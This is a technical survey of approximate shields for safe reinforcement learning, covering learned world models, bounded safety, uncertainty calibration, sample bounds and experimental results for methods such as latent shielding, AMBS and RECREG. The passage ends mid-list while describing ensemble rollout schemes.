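# Approximate Shields Built from Model Ensembles and Learned World Models, and Whether Their Uncertainty Can Be Trusted

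## Shields, learned models and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent that steers a drone or a robot arm can do damage before it has learned to avoid it, and even a fully trained agent is not guaranteed to avoid harmful actions. A shield is a component placed between the agent and its environment that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Control theorists call such a component a safety filter. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shielding from penalising dangerous behaviour in the reward and from giving the agent a separate cost function to keep low. Those approaches change what the agent learns, whereas a shield acts on individual actions at run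 time.

A shield must predict what an action will lead to in order to judge it. The original shields use a model that engineers write in advance. An approximate shield uses a model learned from the agent's own experience, and that model may be wrong without any outward sign.

### The setting and the safety rule

Papers on shielding usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. The agent follows a policy, a possibly random rule for picking an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. When the agent sees only part of the state, such as a camera image that doesn't show speeds, the problem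 becomes a partially observable MDP, and the agent has to choose actions based on its history of observations.

Safety enters through labels on the states. A state may carry the label "collision" or "red light", and a safety rule, written $\Psi$, fixes which combinations the designers allow. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example

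$$\Psi = \neg\text{collision} \wedge (\text{red-light} \Rightarrow \text{stop}),$$

which requires the agent never to collide and to stop whenever the light is red. A violation is a visit to a state where $\Psi$ is false.

### What a classical shield assumes

The classical construction comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). Its running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. To build the shield, the engineers need to know that between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second and that an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. They don't need to know how energy use depends on the water level, because the agent learns that.

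An algorithm computes the shield from those bounds before learning starts. It treats the problem as a game against the worst behaviour the bounds allow, and keeps only the actions after which the agent can still avoid a violation for ever. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could add six litres while nothing drains. Most of a shield's value comes from this planning ahead, because preventing a violation can require acting early, just as a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge.

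The construction gives two guarantees that hold however the agent learns. Correctness means the shielded system never breaks the rule, during learning or afterwards. Minimum interference means the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then produce a violation.

Both, however, depend on the model being conservative, meaning that everything the real environment can do is also possible in the model. The game that produces the shield counts any moment when reality departs from the model as a win for the shield, so the shield guarantees nothing about such moments. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the drone's vision system has classified an object correctly.

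Worst-case reasoning can also be too strict to be useful, since a gust of wind or a failed sensor is nearly always possible, so probabilistic shields tolerate a small risk. They count an action as safe if the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps stays below a threshold. The number of steps is fixed because even a tiny risk per step adds up to near certainty over unlimited time. Könighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone that the wind pushed off course with 5% probability, and compared thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions, but the agents whose shields allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent whose shield allowed no risk.

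### Bounded safety, and what a learned model gives up

Bounded safety is the form of this requirement that most approximate shields use. A state $s$ satisfies it if

$$s \models \mathbb{P}_{\geq 1-\Delta}\left(\Box^{\leq n}\,\Psi\right),$$

that is, if the probability that the rule $\Psi$ holds now and in all of the next $n$ states is at least $1-\Delta$. The box is the logician's symbol for "always", here limited to $n$ steps. With $n = 20$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, at least 95 of every 100 possible continuations, weighted by their probability, must contain no violation. The designer picks both numbers.

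The formula is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. In an example from Goodall and Belardinelli, a robot that looks two steps ahead can avoid a vat of acid beside it and still step onto a conveyor belt that ends in another vat. The allowed risk also applies to each window separately, so an agent that ran a 5% risk in each of fifty successive windows would have about a 92% chance of breaking the rule at some point.

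The probability also depends on how the agent is assumed to behave in future. Könighofer and colleagues assume the safest behaviour still open to the agent, and they show the drawback in a small example. In each of four states the agent may take a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the designer accepts a 10% chance over all four steps. The shield permits the risky action in every state, because the agent could always play safe afterwards. An agent that takes it all four times meets disaster with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, about 34%. Goodall and Belardinelli instead compute the probability under the agent's current policy. This check would step in at the first state here, but in other cases it would block an agent that could still have recovered.

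Goodall and Belardinelli's approximate model-based shielding and the earlier latent shielding of He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, do not use a handwritten model. Both methods need only a way to label the states the agent visits as safe or unsafe, and they estimate the probability in the formula from a model fitted to the agent's experience. Without the handwritten model, they lose the strict guarantees. Goodall and Belardinelli prove probabilistic bounds instead, but the bounds for a learned model assume that its transition probabilities are close to the true ones in every state, which they call a strong assumption.

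When the check fails, a backup policy supplies the action. It can be as simple as braking or landing. In latent shielding, the shield checks the other available actions until it finds one whose predicted future is safe, and picks at random if it finds none. Approximate model-based shielding trains a separate backup policy. A backup policy helps only if the shield switches to it while the unsafe state can still be avoided.

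### Two kinds of learned model

If the agent can measure the state directly, for instance as a list of joint angles and speeds, the usual choice is a probabilistic ensemble. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, train five neural networks on the same task. Each network takes the current state and action and outputs a bell curve over the next state, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$. For each observed next state $s'$, training minimises

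$$(\mu - s')^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu - s') + \log\det\Sigma .$$

The first term penalises error, but less so where the network predicts a large variance. The second penalises large predicted variance, so the loss is lowest when the variance matches the size of the errors. Each network trains on its own random resample of the data. Where data are plentiful, the networks make similar predictions, and where data are scarce, their predictions can differ. A shield can therefore read both the variance predicted by each network and the spread between the networks' means.

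If the agent sees only images, predicting every pixel of the next frame is impractical, so a latent world model predicts a compact code instead. The dominant design is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), used by the Dreamer family of agents. An encoder turns the current image $o_t$ into a code $z_t$, and a recurrent state $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ summarises past codes and actions. A transition model predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ without the image, and is trained to bring its predictions close to the encoder's output. Prediction heads use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the reward and whether the episode ends, and to reconstruct the image. He et al. add a violation predictor, a head that labels a latent state as safe or unsafe.

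After training, the transition model can run forward for many steps without images, producing a rollout that the shield can check for violations. Because the shield checks codes rather than images, the violation predictor cannot detect a hazard that the code omits, even one that was clearly visible in the image.

An RSSM represents randomness in the environment through its random code. It has only one transition model, so researchers add other networks whose disagreement they can measure. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains five extra networks to predict the next latent state and compares their predictions.

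### Chance and ignorance

The two quantities that an ensemble provides represent two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance, and epistemic uncertainty is due to missing knowledge. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference by asking whether the next toss of a coin will come up heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer 50% in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land.

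Asking five people both questions shows how an ensemble works. All five answer "fifty-fifty" about the coin, so they agree with one another although each is unsure. About the word they guess, some choosing head and some tail, and their disagreement shows that they don't know. The method can fail if all five learned from the same faulty phrasebook, because they will then agree, confidently, on the wrong answer.

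A shield needs to treat the two differently. It can compare a 3% chance of skidding on a well-studied surface with $\Delta$, but a 3% estimate for a surface the agent has never driven on is a guess, so comparing it with $\Delta$ means very little.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that more data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks often define it that way. The effect depends on where the data come from. In Young's construction there are two places, and a hidden fair coin decides what happens at the second. Observations at the first place are random and carry no information about the coin, so even a million of them leave the uncertainty about the second place unchanged, while a single visit to the second place removes it. If a small share $\eta$ of the data comes from the second place, $n$ observations still reduce the uncertainty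 very little unless $\eta$ is at least about $1/n$. The agent behind a shield is in a similar position. The shield steers it away from suspicious states, so its data come mostly from states the shield already permits, and more experience of those states need not teach the model anything about the rest.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to each refer to several different mathematical quantities, and then treat those quantities as interchangeable. It is safer to regard ensemble disagreement as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, possibly a poor one, than as epistemic uncertainty itself.

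### Calibration, ranking and scale

One test of an uncertainty estimate is calibration. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) calls a model calibrated if the transitions it gives a probability of 0.8 occur about 80% of the time. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) applies the same idea to intervals for continuous quantities such as position, so a 90% interval should contain the true value about 90% of the time.

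Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated interval. For a bell-curve prediction with standard deviation $\sigma$, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) uses a standard of 68% of true values within one $\sigma$ of the prediction and 95% within two.

Calibration alone does not make a model useful to a shield. A model that assigned every action the average risk, say 2%, could be perfectly calibrated, but a shield built on it would block either every action or none. Coverage is also an average, so it can hide failures in the states that matter most. Suppose a model's 95% intervals contain the truth in 950 of 980 routine steps and in none of 20 steps near a hazard. Its overall coverage is 950 out of 1,000, which matches the nominal 95%.

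Singh therefore separates ranking from scale. Ranking concerns whether larger stated uncertainty goes with larger error. Spearman's correlation measures this by comparing only the order of the uncertainties with the order of the errors. Scale concerns whether the stated uncertainty is the right size. In the made-up example below, two models predict where a robot will stop after each of five actions. Their errors are the same but their spreads, used as $\sigma$, differ.

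| Action | Actual error (cm) | Spread from model A (cm) | Spread from model B (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 16 | 5 | 10 |

Model A's spread ranks the errors perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 1, but every error is more than twice its spread. Three of Model B's five errors fall within one spread and all five fall within two, which is about what we would expect from a calibrated model on so few cases. However, Model B's spread does not indicate that action 5 is riskier than action 1.

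Suppose model A predicts that action 4 will stop the robot 10 cm short of a wall, and the shield requires a margin of two spreads, or 8 cm. The shield allows the action, but the robot needs 14 cm more than predicted to stop, so it hits the wall.

Multiplying every spread from model A by 3.5 would have prevented this without changing the ranking, but no multiplier would fix model B. Bad scale is therefore the easier fault to fix. However, engineers have to work out the multiplier from states they have data on, and it must still be right in the states where the shield relies on it.

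### Two ways to be wrong

A shield can block a safe action or allow an unsafe one. He and colleagues expect an inaccurate world model to cause both errors, because it will mislabel some safe states and some unsafe ones. Raising $\Delta$ lets more actions through, so the shield blocks fewer safe actions but allows more unsafe ones. Lowering it has the opposite effect.

Blocking a safe action reduces reward and keeps the agent from learning what that action would have done. He and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a violation predictor starts out labelling every state unsafe. The shield then stops the agent from exploring, so the predictor never receives the data that would correct it. They therefore leave the shield off at the start of training and switch it on only once the model's loss levels off, which leaves the agent unprotected when it is least skilled.

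A shield that passes an unsafe action allows a safety violation, usually because its model is overconfident and assigns too little probability to a bad outcome. Malik and colleagues give the example of a planner whose predicted distribution is so narrow that it misses a collision.

Overconfidence is most dangerous in states unlike the training data, known as out-of-distribution states, because the shield has no record of past errors there. Chua and colleagues point out that the variance predicted by a single network takes arbitrary values on such inputs, so it does not help much. That leaves disagreement between models to detect these states, and an approximate shield is only as safe as that signal is reliable. Experiments can test its reliability by checking whether the stated uncertainty rises far enough in the states where the predictions are wrong.

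## Estimating the chance of a violation from imagined rollouts

Checking bounded safety requires the probability of a violation, which a latent world model makes simple to estimate. The shield runs the model forward many times from the current latent state, each time starting with the agent's proposed action, and uses the share of rollouts that contain a violation as its estimate. Papers on Dreamer agents call these rollouts "imagined" because the agent takes no real steps. The estimate can be wrong because the sample is small or because the model is wrong. Error from small samples is fairly easy to handle in theory, but error from a wrong model is much harder.

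### Latent shielding

He and colleagues started from bounded prescience shielding, a method for agents that train in a computer simulation. The shield looks a few steps ahead by running the simulator, so it needs no learned model, but it does need the simulator whenever the agent acts. They replaced the simulator with the RSSM of a Dreamer agent and added the violation predictor. They train the predictor together with the rest of the model, using the safety labels the agent has collected, and give unsafe examples three times the weight of safe ones.

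The check works as follows:

1. The model takes the proposed action from the current latent state and continues for $H$ steps. The later actions come from the agent's own policy, plus a little random noise.
2. The violation predictor labels every state in the rollout. One unsafe state makes the whole rollout unsafe.
3. The shield repeats this $N$ times. If the share of unsafe rollouts exceeds a threshold, it rejects the action and searches the others for one with a safe predicted future.

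The shield draws the later actions from the agent's policy, so it mostly simulates futures the agent is likely to enter, and the noise adds some less likely ones. This lets it look further ahead than it could by trying every sequence of actions. The horizons were still short, at 2 steps in one test environment and 6 in the other.

The samples were also small. In the environment with the six-step horizon, the shield drew 10 rollouts and used a threshold of 0.15, so it passed an action if at most one rollout was unsafe. An action with a 30% risk of a violation would pass about 15% of the time, even with a perfect model.

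That environment, Cliff Driver, has a car accelerating towards a cliff edge, and its controls sometimes repeat the previous action. The other, Visual Grid World, shows the agent an image of a grid in which it must reach targets and avoid red squares. On average over five training runs, the shield cut violations per episode after training from 2.25 to 0.30 on a fixed grid, and from 33.7 to 4.5 on grids whose layout varied. It helped less during training, when total violations fell from 2,306 to 1,262 on the fixed grid and from 15,309 to 14,018 on the varying ones.

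The shield that used the real simulator had no violations on either grid, during or after training. Errors in the learned model don't explain all of that gap, because He and colleagues left their shield off for the first episodes. The simulator-based shield was also more conservative and earned less reward on both grids. It did have violations in Cliff Driver, where the controls can stick at random. When they stuck half the time, it had about 80 violations during training, against 92 for latent shielding and 158 for the unshielded agent.

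Latent shielding gives up the strict guarantee of a classical shield, and the agent has to visit some unsafe states before the predictor can recognise them. In return, engineers can decode the rollouts that triggered an intervention back into images and see what the model predicted.

### Approximate model-based shielding

Goodall and Belardinelli kept the idea of sampling futures but changed most of the rest of the method. Their first version, described in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), used DreamerV2. The full method, approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), uses DreamerV3.

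Goodall and Belardinelli replace the safe-or-unsafe label with a cost predictor, trained to output 0 for a safe state and a fixed cost $C$, set to 10, for a violation. Because the output is a number, the predictor can divide the cost of a violation between neighbouring states when its timing is uncertain. If a collision is equally likely to happen at step 7 or step 8, the predictor can output 5 for each, which adds up to the cost of a full violation, whereas a label with a 50% cut-off could miss the collision at both steps.

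AMBS trains a backup policy alongside the agent's main policy, called the task policy. Both learn from imagined rollouts, the task policy to maximise reward and the backup policy only to minimise predicted cost. If engineers already have a reliable backup policy, they can use that instead.

The third addition is a pair of safety critics, networks that take a latent state and estimate the total discounted cost the agent would incur by following the task policy from there. AMBS runs each rollout for only 15 steps because errors accumulate in longer ones, and it uses the critics to estimate the cost after that, so the check nominally covers 30 steps. A shield can therefore learn to avoid a conveyor belt that ends in acid beyond its rollout horizon.

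AMBS takes the lower of the two critics' estimates, since an overestimate would make the shield block too many actions. It also treats any violation as the end of the episode, so repeated violations cannot raise the estimate above $C$.

To check an action, the shield plays it in the world model, continues with the task policy, and samples $m$ rollouts of $H = 15$ steps. It then computes for each rollout $\tau$

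$$\text{cost}(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^{t-1}\,\hat{c}_t + \min\{v_1, v_2\},$$

where $\hat{c}_t$ is the predicted cost at step $t$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the critics' estimates at the last state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, set to 0.997, gives later costs slightly less weight. A rollout counts as safe if its cost is below $\gamma^{T-1}C$, with $T = 30$. The reasoning is that one violation at any point in the first 30 steps costs at least that much, so a lower total means no violation occurred.

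That reasoning holds when each cost is exactly 0 or $C$, but a critic outputs an average. With the published numbers, $\gamma^{29}C$ is about 9.17 out of a possible 10. Suppose a rollout has no predicted cost of its own and ends in a state from which half of all continuations lead to a crash. An accurate critic would output roughly 5, so the rollout counts as safe. The critics can therefore flag a rollout only if, by the end of its 15 steps, a violation is at least about 92% certain. They can detect the inevitable fall from the conveyor belt, but they would miss a 50% chance of a skid at step 20.

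With the critics, the shield doesn't have to simulate the extra steps. But the critics also learn from rollouts of the same world model, so any error in the model's dynamics can still affect their estimates.

Finally, the shield computes the share of safe rollouts, $\tilde{\mu}$. It passes the action if

$$\tilde{\mu} \geq 1 - \Delta + \epsilon$$

and otherwise lets the backup policy act. The margin $\epsilon$ allows for error in the estimate. If $\tilde{\mu}$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the true probability, every action that passes does satisfy bounded safety. The price is that the shield also blocks some actions that satisfy it. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that subtracting $\epsilon$ instead of adding it would have the opposite effect, so that the shield would block no acceptable action but would allow some unacceptable ones.

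### How many samples, and how accurate a model

Suppose first that the shield could sample from the real environment. Each sampled future is then either safe or not, like a coin toss, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share of safe futures can stray from the true probability $\mu$:

$$\Pr\left[\,|\tilde{\mu} - \mu| \geq \epsilon\,\right] \leq 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives Theorem 1 of Goodall and Belardinelli. The estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

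$$m \geq \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The formula does not depend on the number of states in the environment or the number of possible futures, which is why sampling works for video games.

Theorem 2 covers the case where the samples come from a learned model. Write $\hat{\mu}$ for the probability of a safe future according to the model. The total error is at most the sampling error plus the model error:

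$$|\tilde{\mu} - \mu| \leq |\tilde{\mu} - \hat{\mu}| + |\hat{\mu} - \mu|.$$

The proof in the appendix allots $\epsilon/2$ to each. Halving the error allowed for sampling quadruples the number of samples, so the requirement becomes

$$m \geq \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

To keep the model's half within its limit, the theorem assumes that, for every state, the model's distribution over the next state is within a total variation distance $\alpha \leq \epsilon/n$ of the true one, where $n$ is the number of steps the check looks ahead. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.

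The $n$ appears because errors accumulate over the rollout. If the one-step predictions are off by at most $\alpha$, the predicted distribution after $t$ steps can be off by as much as $\alpha t$. With a margin of 0.09, the one-step error can be at most 0.006 for a 15-step check, 0.003 for 30 steps and 0.0009 for 100 steps. Looking further ahead catches more hazards but requires a more accurate model.

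Even these figures are probably too generous. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) restates the theorem for continuous states with a new condition, which implies a one-step distance of at most $\epsilon/2n$, half the earlier figure.

A simple example supports the stricter number. Suppose that in every state the real environment has a 0.3% chance of a crash on the next step, and the model predicts none. The one-step distance is 0.003, exactly what the 2023 theorem allows for a 30-step check. The true chance of a crash within 30 steps is $1 - 0.997^{30}$, or about 8.6%, but the model's estimate is zero, so the error is nearly twice the 4.5 percentage points the proof allows for model error. The proof averages the drift over the 30 steps, but a crash at any one of them makes the whole window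 unsafe.

### The published settings

Goodall and Belardinelli set $\Delta = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.09$ and $m = 512$ in all their Atari experiments. The shield therefore allows an action only if at least 99% of the rollouts (507 of the 512) are safe.

With a tolerance of $\Delta = 0.1$, the shield in practice allows only about 1% predicted risk, because the margin reserves the other nine percentage points for error. If an action's risk under the model is exactly 1%, about five of the 512 rollouts will be unsafe on average, and random variation alone will make the shield block the action about four times in ten.

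If the model were perfect, Theorem 1 would give the estimate more than 99.9% confidence. Theorem 2, with its halved allowance, gives

$$\delta = 2e^{-512 \times 0.09^2/2} \approx 0.25,$$

or about 75% confidence. Reaching 95% would take 911 samples, and 99% would take 1,309.

The two 2023 papers give smaller values of $\delta$ for the same 512 samples. The first gives roughly 0.1 in a footnote, and the second lists 0.01 among its settings. Both rely on a bound that covers only overestimates of safety, since underestimates do no harm. A one-sided version of Theorem 2 gives 0.13, which is consistent with the footnote but not with the 0.01.

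But Hoeffding's inequality is very loose here because it must hold for any probability, and estimates of probabilities near 1 vary much less from sample to sample. If a model stays within its 4.5-point allowance in a state where the true chance of a safe future is just under 90%, the model's own probability of a safe future is at most about 94.5%. The chance that 507 or more of 512 rollouts are safe is then less than one in a million. So 512 samples are plenty, and the 75% from Hoeffding's inequality greatly understates how well the sampling works.

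The accuracy required of the model is much harder to achieve. A 30-step check with a margin of 0.09 needs a one-step distance of at most 0.003 in every state, or 0.0015 under the 2024 version. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the condition may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety. Accuracy is hard to achieve in those states, because a working shield keeps the agent away from many of them. In small environments the agent can meet the condition by visiting each state often enough, but this is infeasible with image observations.

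For images, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if the latent state captures everything in the history that bears on the true state, then the divergence between predicted and actual latent states is an upper bound on the divergence between predicted and actual true states. Dreamer's training loss includes a latent divergence of this kind, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the transition model's prediction and the encoder's output. KL divergence is another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when they are identical.

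Training therefore reduces the right quantity, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce that quantity enough to meet the 2024 theorem's condition for a reliable shield estimate (Theorem 2). For the published settings, the theorem requires a KL divergence of at most 0.0000045 in every state. Dreamer minimises an average over the sequences in its memory, which gives little assurance about any single state and none about states the agent has never visited. DreamerV3 also uses free bits, a technique that removes the penalty once the divergence falls below 1 nat (the natural unit of information), which is more than 200,000 times the theorem's limit.

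### Many samples from one model

All 512 rollouts come from the same model, so sampling more of them brings the estimate closer to the model's own probability $\hat{\mu}$ but does not change the difference between $\hat{\mu}$ and the true probability $\mu$.

Suppose a car has never driven on ice, and its world model predicts that it will brake on ice as it does on a dry road. The true chance of a crash on approaching a junction is 20%, but under the model it is 0.2%. On average, one of the 512 rollouts ends in a crash, and the shield lets the car proceed. With 50,000 rollouts, about 100 would end in a crash, and the shield would still let the car proceed, because the extra rollouts only make the estimate of the model's 0.2% more precise.

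Differences among the rollouts reflect the randomness the model has learned, so they estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Only the margin $\epsilon$ allows for epistemic uncertainty, and it is the same in every state, however often the agent has visited it. If the model is wrong by 20 percentage points on ice and by almost nothing on dry roads, a fixed margin of nine points is too small on ice and needlessly large on dry roads.

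### The Atari results of 2023

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games for which earlier researchers had written safety rules. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent must not crash. In Seaquest, it steers a submarine that must not be hit, run out of oxygen or surface without a rescued diver. Each agent trained for 10 million steps with the same settings in every game. The comparison included DreamerV3 without a shield and DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian method, which subtracts a weighted penalty for violations from the reward and adjusts the weight during training. The table gives the total violations during training and the best score in any episode.

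| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, AMBS | Violations, Lagrangian | Best score, no shield | Best score, AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

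Violations fell in all five games, by amounts ranging from 21% in Enduro to 97% in KungFuMaster. In Enduro, two standard agents with neither a shield nor a world model had even fewer violations, 108,000 and 129,012. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to that game. Scores mostly stayed about the same or improved, probably because breaking the rules in these games usually loses the agent points or lives anyway.

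Every figure comes from a single training run, and results in reinforcement learning can vary a good deal between runs. The first version of the method, also with one run per game, cut violations in Seaquest from 15,697 to 4,889, but its best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040. With DreamerV3, the score rose thirtyfold. The two results do not contradict each other, because the experiments used different versions of Dreamer and slightly different safety rules, but they make it hard to attribute the rise to the shield.

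The experiments also measure the number of violations but not the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. A shield with badly wrong probabilities can still reduce violations if it blocks enough dangerous actions. Goodall and Belardinelli left empirical tests of their bounds for future work, even in small environments where the true probabilities are easy to compute. They note that the method guarantees little early in training, when the model, the critics and the backup policy are still poor.

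### Continuous control

The 2024 paper moved AMBS to Safety Gym, where simulated robots must drive to a series of goals without entering marked hazard zones. The agent sees camera images and controls its motors with continuous commands. The shortest route often runs through a hazard, so reward and safety conflict, whereas in the Atari games they mostly don't.

The conflict exposed a fault in the original design. The task policy, trained only for reward, proposes driving through the hazard, and the shield overrides it by switching to a second policy, which brakes. The same thing happens at the next step, so the robot stalls at the edge of the hazard. Goodall and Belardinelli thought this explained why plain AMBS gave very uneven results on these tasks.

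To fix this, they also gave the task policy some information about safety. The simplest version subtracts the expected cost from the reward when updating the policy. Two others also reduce how much the policy learns from rewards earned unsafely. One scales the reward according to how much an action worsens the backup policy's expected outcome, and the other scales it down on any imagined rollout that contains a violation.

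Across five runs on each task, all three versions had far fewer violations than DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty. The version with the simplest penalty had 9,354 violations against 24,996 on PointGoal1, the easiest task; 29,720 against 52,157 on the harder PointGoal2; and 11,423 against 28,639 on CarGoal1, where the vehicle is harder to control. But the shielded agents earned less reward, with an average return of 10.6 against 15.8 on PointGoal2. In a longer run of 10 million frames, the agent with the simplest penalty appeared to become unstable, while the other two did not.

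These experiments are better than the Atari ones, with five runs and reported confidence intervals, but they test the shield and penalty together, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the estimated probabilities. Several thousand violations in a million frames would also be far too many for a real robot.

### Checking the backup policy instead

AMBS has another weakness that a perfect model would not fix. The check estimates whether the agent would stay safe under its task policy. If it predicts a violation, the backup policy takes over, but the check does not establish that the backup can still prevent the violation. Even with a perfect model, the shield could allow an action with a 1% risk and, in the unlucky case, the agent would be in a state one step later where no policy can avoid a crash.

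In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the shield uses the model to simulate taking the proposed action and then following the *backup* policy. It allows the action if the estimated risk of ever breaking the rule stays below a small budget for that step. As long as the estimates are right, the agent very rarely enters a state from which it has no good way to avoid breaking the rule.

This bounds the risk of a whole episode, which AMBS did not do. The proof assumes that the backup policy is safe enough from the starting state and that the step budgets add up to no more than the total risk allowed. After the last action the shield allows, the backup policy acts alone, and its risk is below that step's budget. The risk from earlier steps is at most the sum of their budgets, so the total stays within the limit. This holds for any task policy.

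But dividing a total risk of 5% evenly over an episode of 500 steps leaves a budget of only 0.0001 per step. About 30,000 sampled futures, all of them safe, would be needed to be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.0001. For a 30-step check, the paper's condition on the model would then require a one-step total variation distance of at most about 0.0000033 for every state and action.

Goodall and Belardinelli say that dividing the risk budget evenly across steps is typically too conservative. They describe a running budget that shrinks at each step only by the immediate risk the agent takes. Designers can also tune the step budget, but they then lose the guarantee.

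In small environments with countable states, *RECREG* reached its target safety level in almost all cases. It missed the target mostly in the larger environments, where the agent had trouble exploring or estimating the risk. The version for images uses DreamerV3 with a cost predictor, much as AMBS does, and its guarantee again assumes an accurate model.

Over five runs on Seaquest, it earned more reward than both AMBS and the Lagrangian agent and kept the violation rate low. One of the two safety rules required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, so the shield had to track past events as well as the current state. The other rule was so close to what good play already requires that DreamerV3 rarely broke it even without a safety mechanism, which makes that half of the test less informative.

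Checking the backup policy makes better use of the model's predictions, but those predictions still come from a single RSSM. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), also by Goodall and Belardinelli, combines the backup check with Gaussian processes instead. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance, which normally grows with distance from the data, so it provides the estimate of epistemic uncertainty that a single RSSM lacks. However, Gaussian processes work poorly with high-dimensional inputs such as images, which is why researchers turned to neural networks.

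*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a latent space, but not rollouts. It shields agents that use their recent history to adapt to a new task. An ensemble of critics estimates the future cost of each action, and the method compares this with the agent's remaining safety budget. The method still learns a transition model, but only to shape the latent space and to help researchers analyse it.

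## Measuring ensemble disagreement and feeding it to a shield

Approximate model-based shielding samples all 512 rollouts from one model, so sampling more of them does not reveal that model's mistakes. An ensemble gives the shield several models to compare. The designers have to make the models differ, run them forward together, measure their disagreement as a single number, and decide how the shield uses that number.

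### Why the members differ

Chua and colleagues train each network on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the log of past transitions and equal in size to the log. Any one transition is missing from about 37% of such samples. This hardly matters for common situations, because every network still trains on plenty of similar cases. But if a robot has skidded only once, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of five networks never trains on the skid, and that network will probably make a different prediction for the same surface than the networks that did.

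In a "deep ensemble", each network starts from different random weights and is usually trained on the data in a different order. Singh notes that the standard recipe relies on these two differences. Where data are scarce, training does little to correct them, so the predictions still depend on each network's starting weights.

The ensemble members still learn from the same log, usually with the same architecture and loss. A hazard absent from the log is absent from every bootstrap sample, so the networks disagree about it only if they happen to extrapolate differently.

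Some designs share even more. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) predict the motion of a four-legged robot with a single recurrent network, the trunk, which feeds five small output heads. This takes much less compute than five full models but, as Singh points out, the heads can disagree only about what the trunk passes on. If the trunk drops the detail that separates a wet floor from a dry one, all five heads get the same input on both.

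An RSSM, a type of latent world model, learns its latent code and its dynamics at the same time, so an ensemble of dynamics models would be learning to predict a code that keeps changing. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found that ensembling the dynamics inside the model gave weaker latent codes and less reliable uncertainty. They instead freeze the trained world model and, like Berger and colleagues, add separate networks that predict the next latent state. They acknowledge that the spread of these networks may not faithfully capture the uncertainty of the world model itself, whose rollouts the shield acts on.

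### Running several models forward

A rollout from one model has one obvious next step, but an ensemble offers five. Chua and colleagues simulate 20 futures, which they call particles, and compare several ways of choosing among the members' predictions:

- In TS1, each particle draws a new member at random at every step.
- In TS∞, each particle keeps the same member for the whole rollout.
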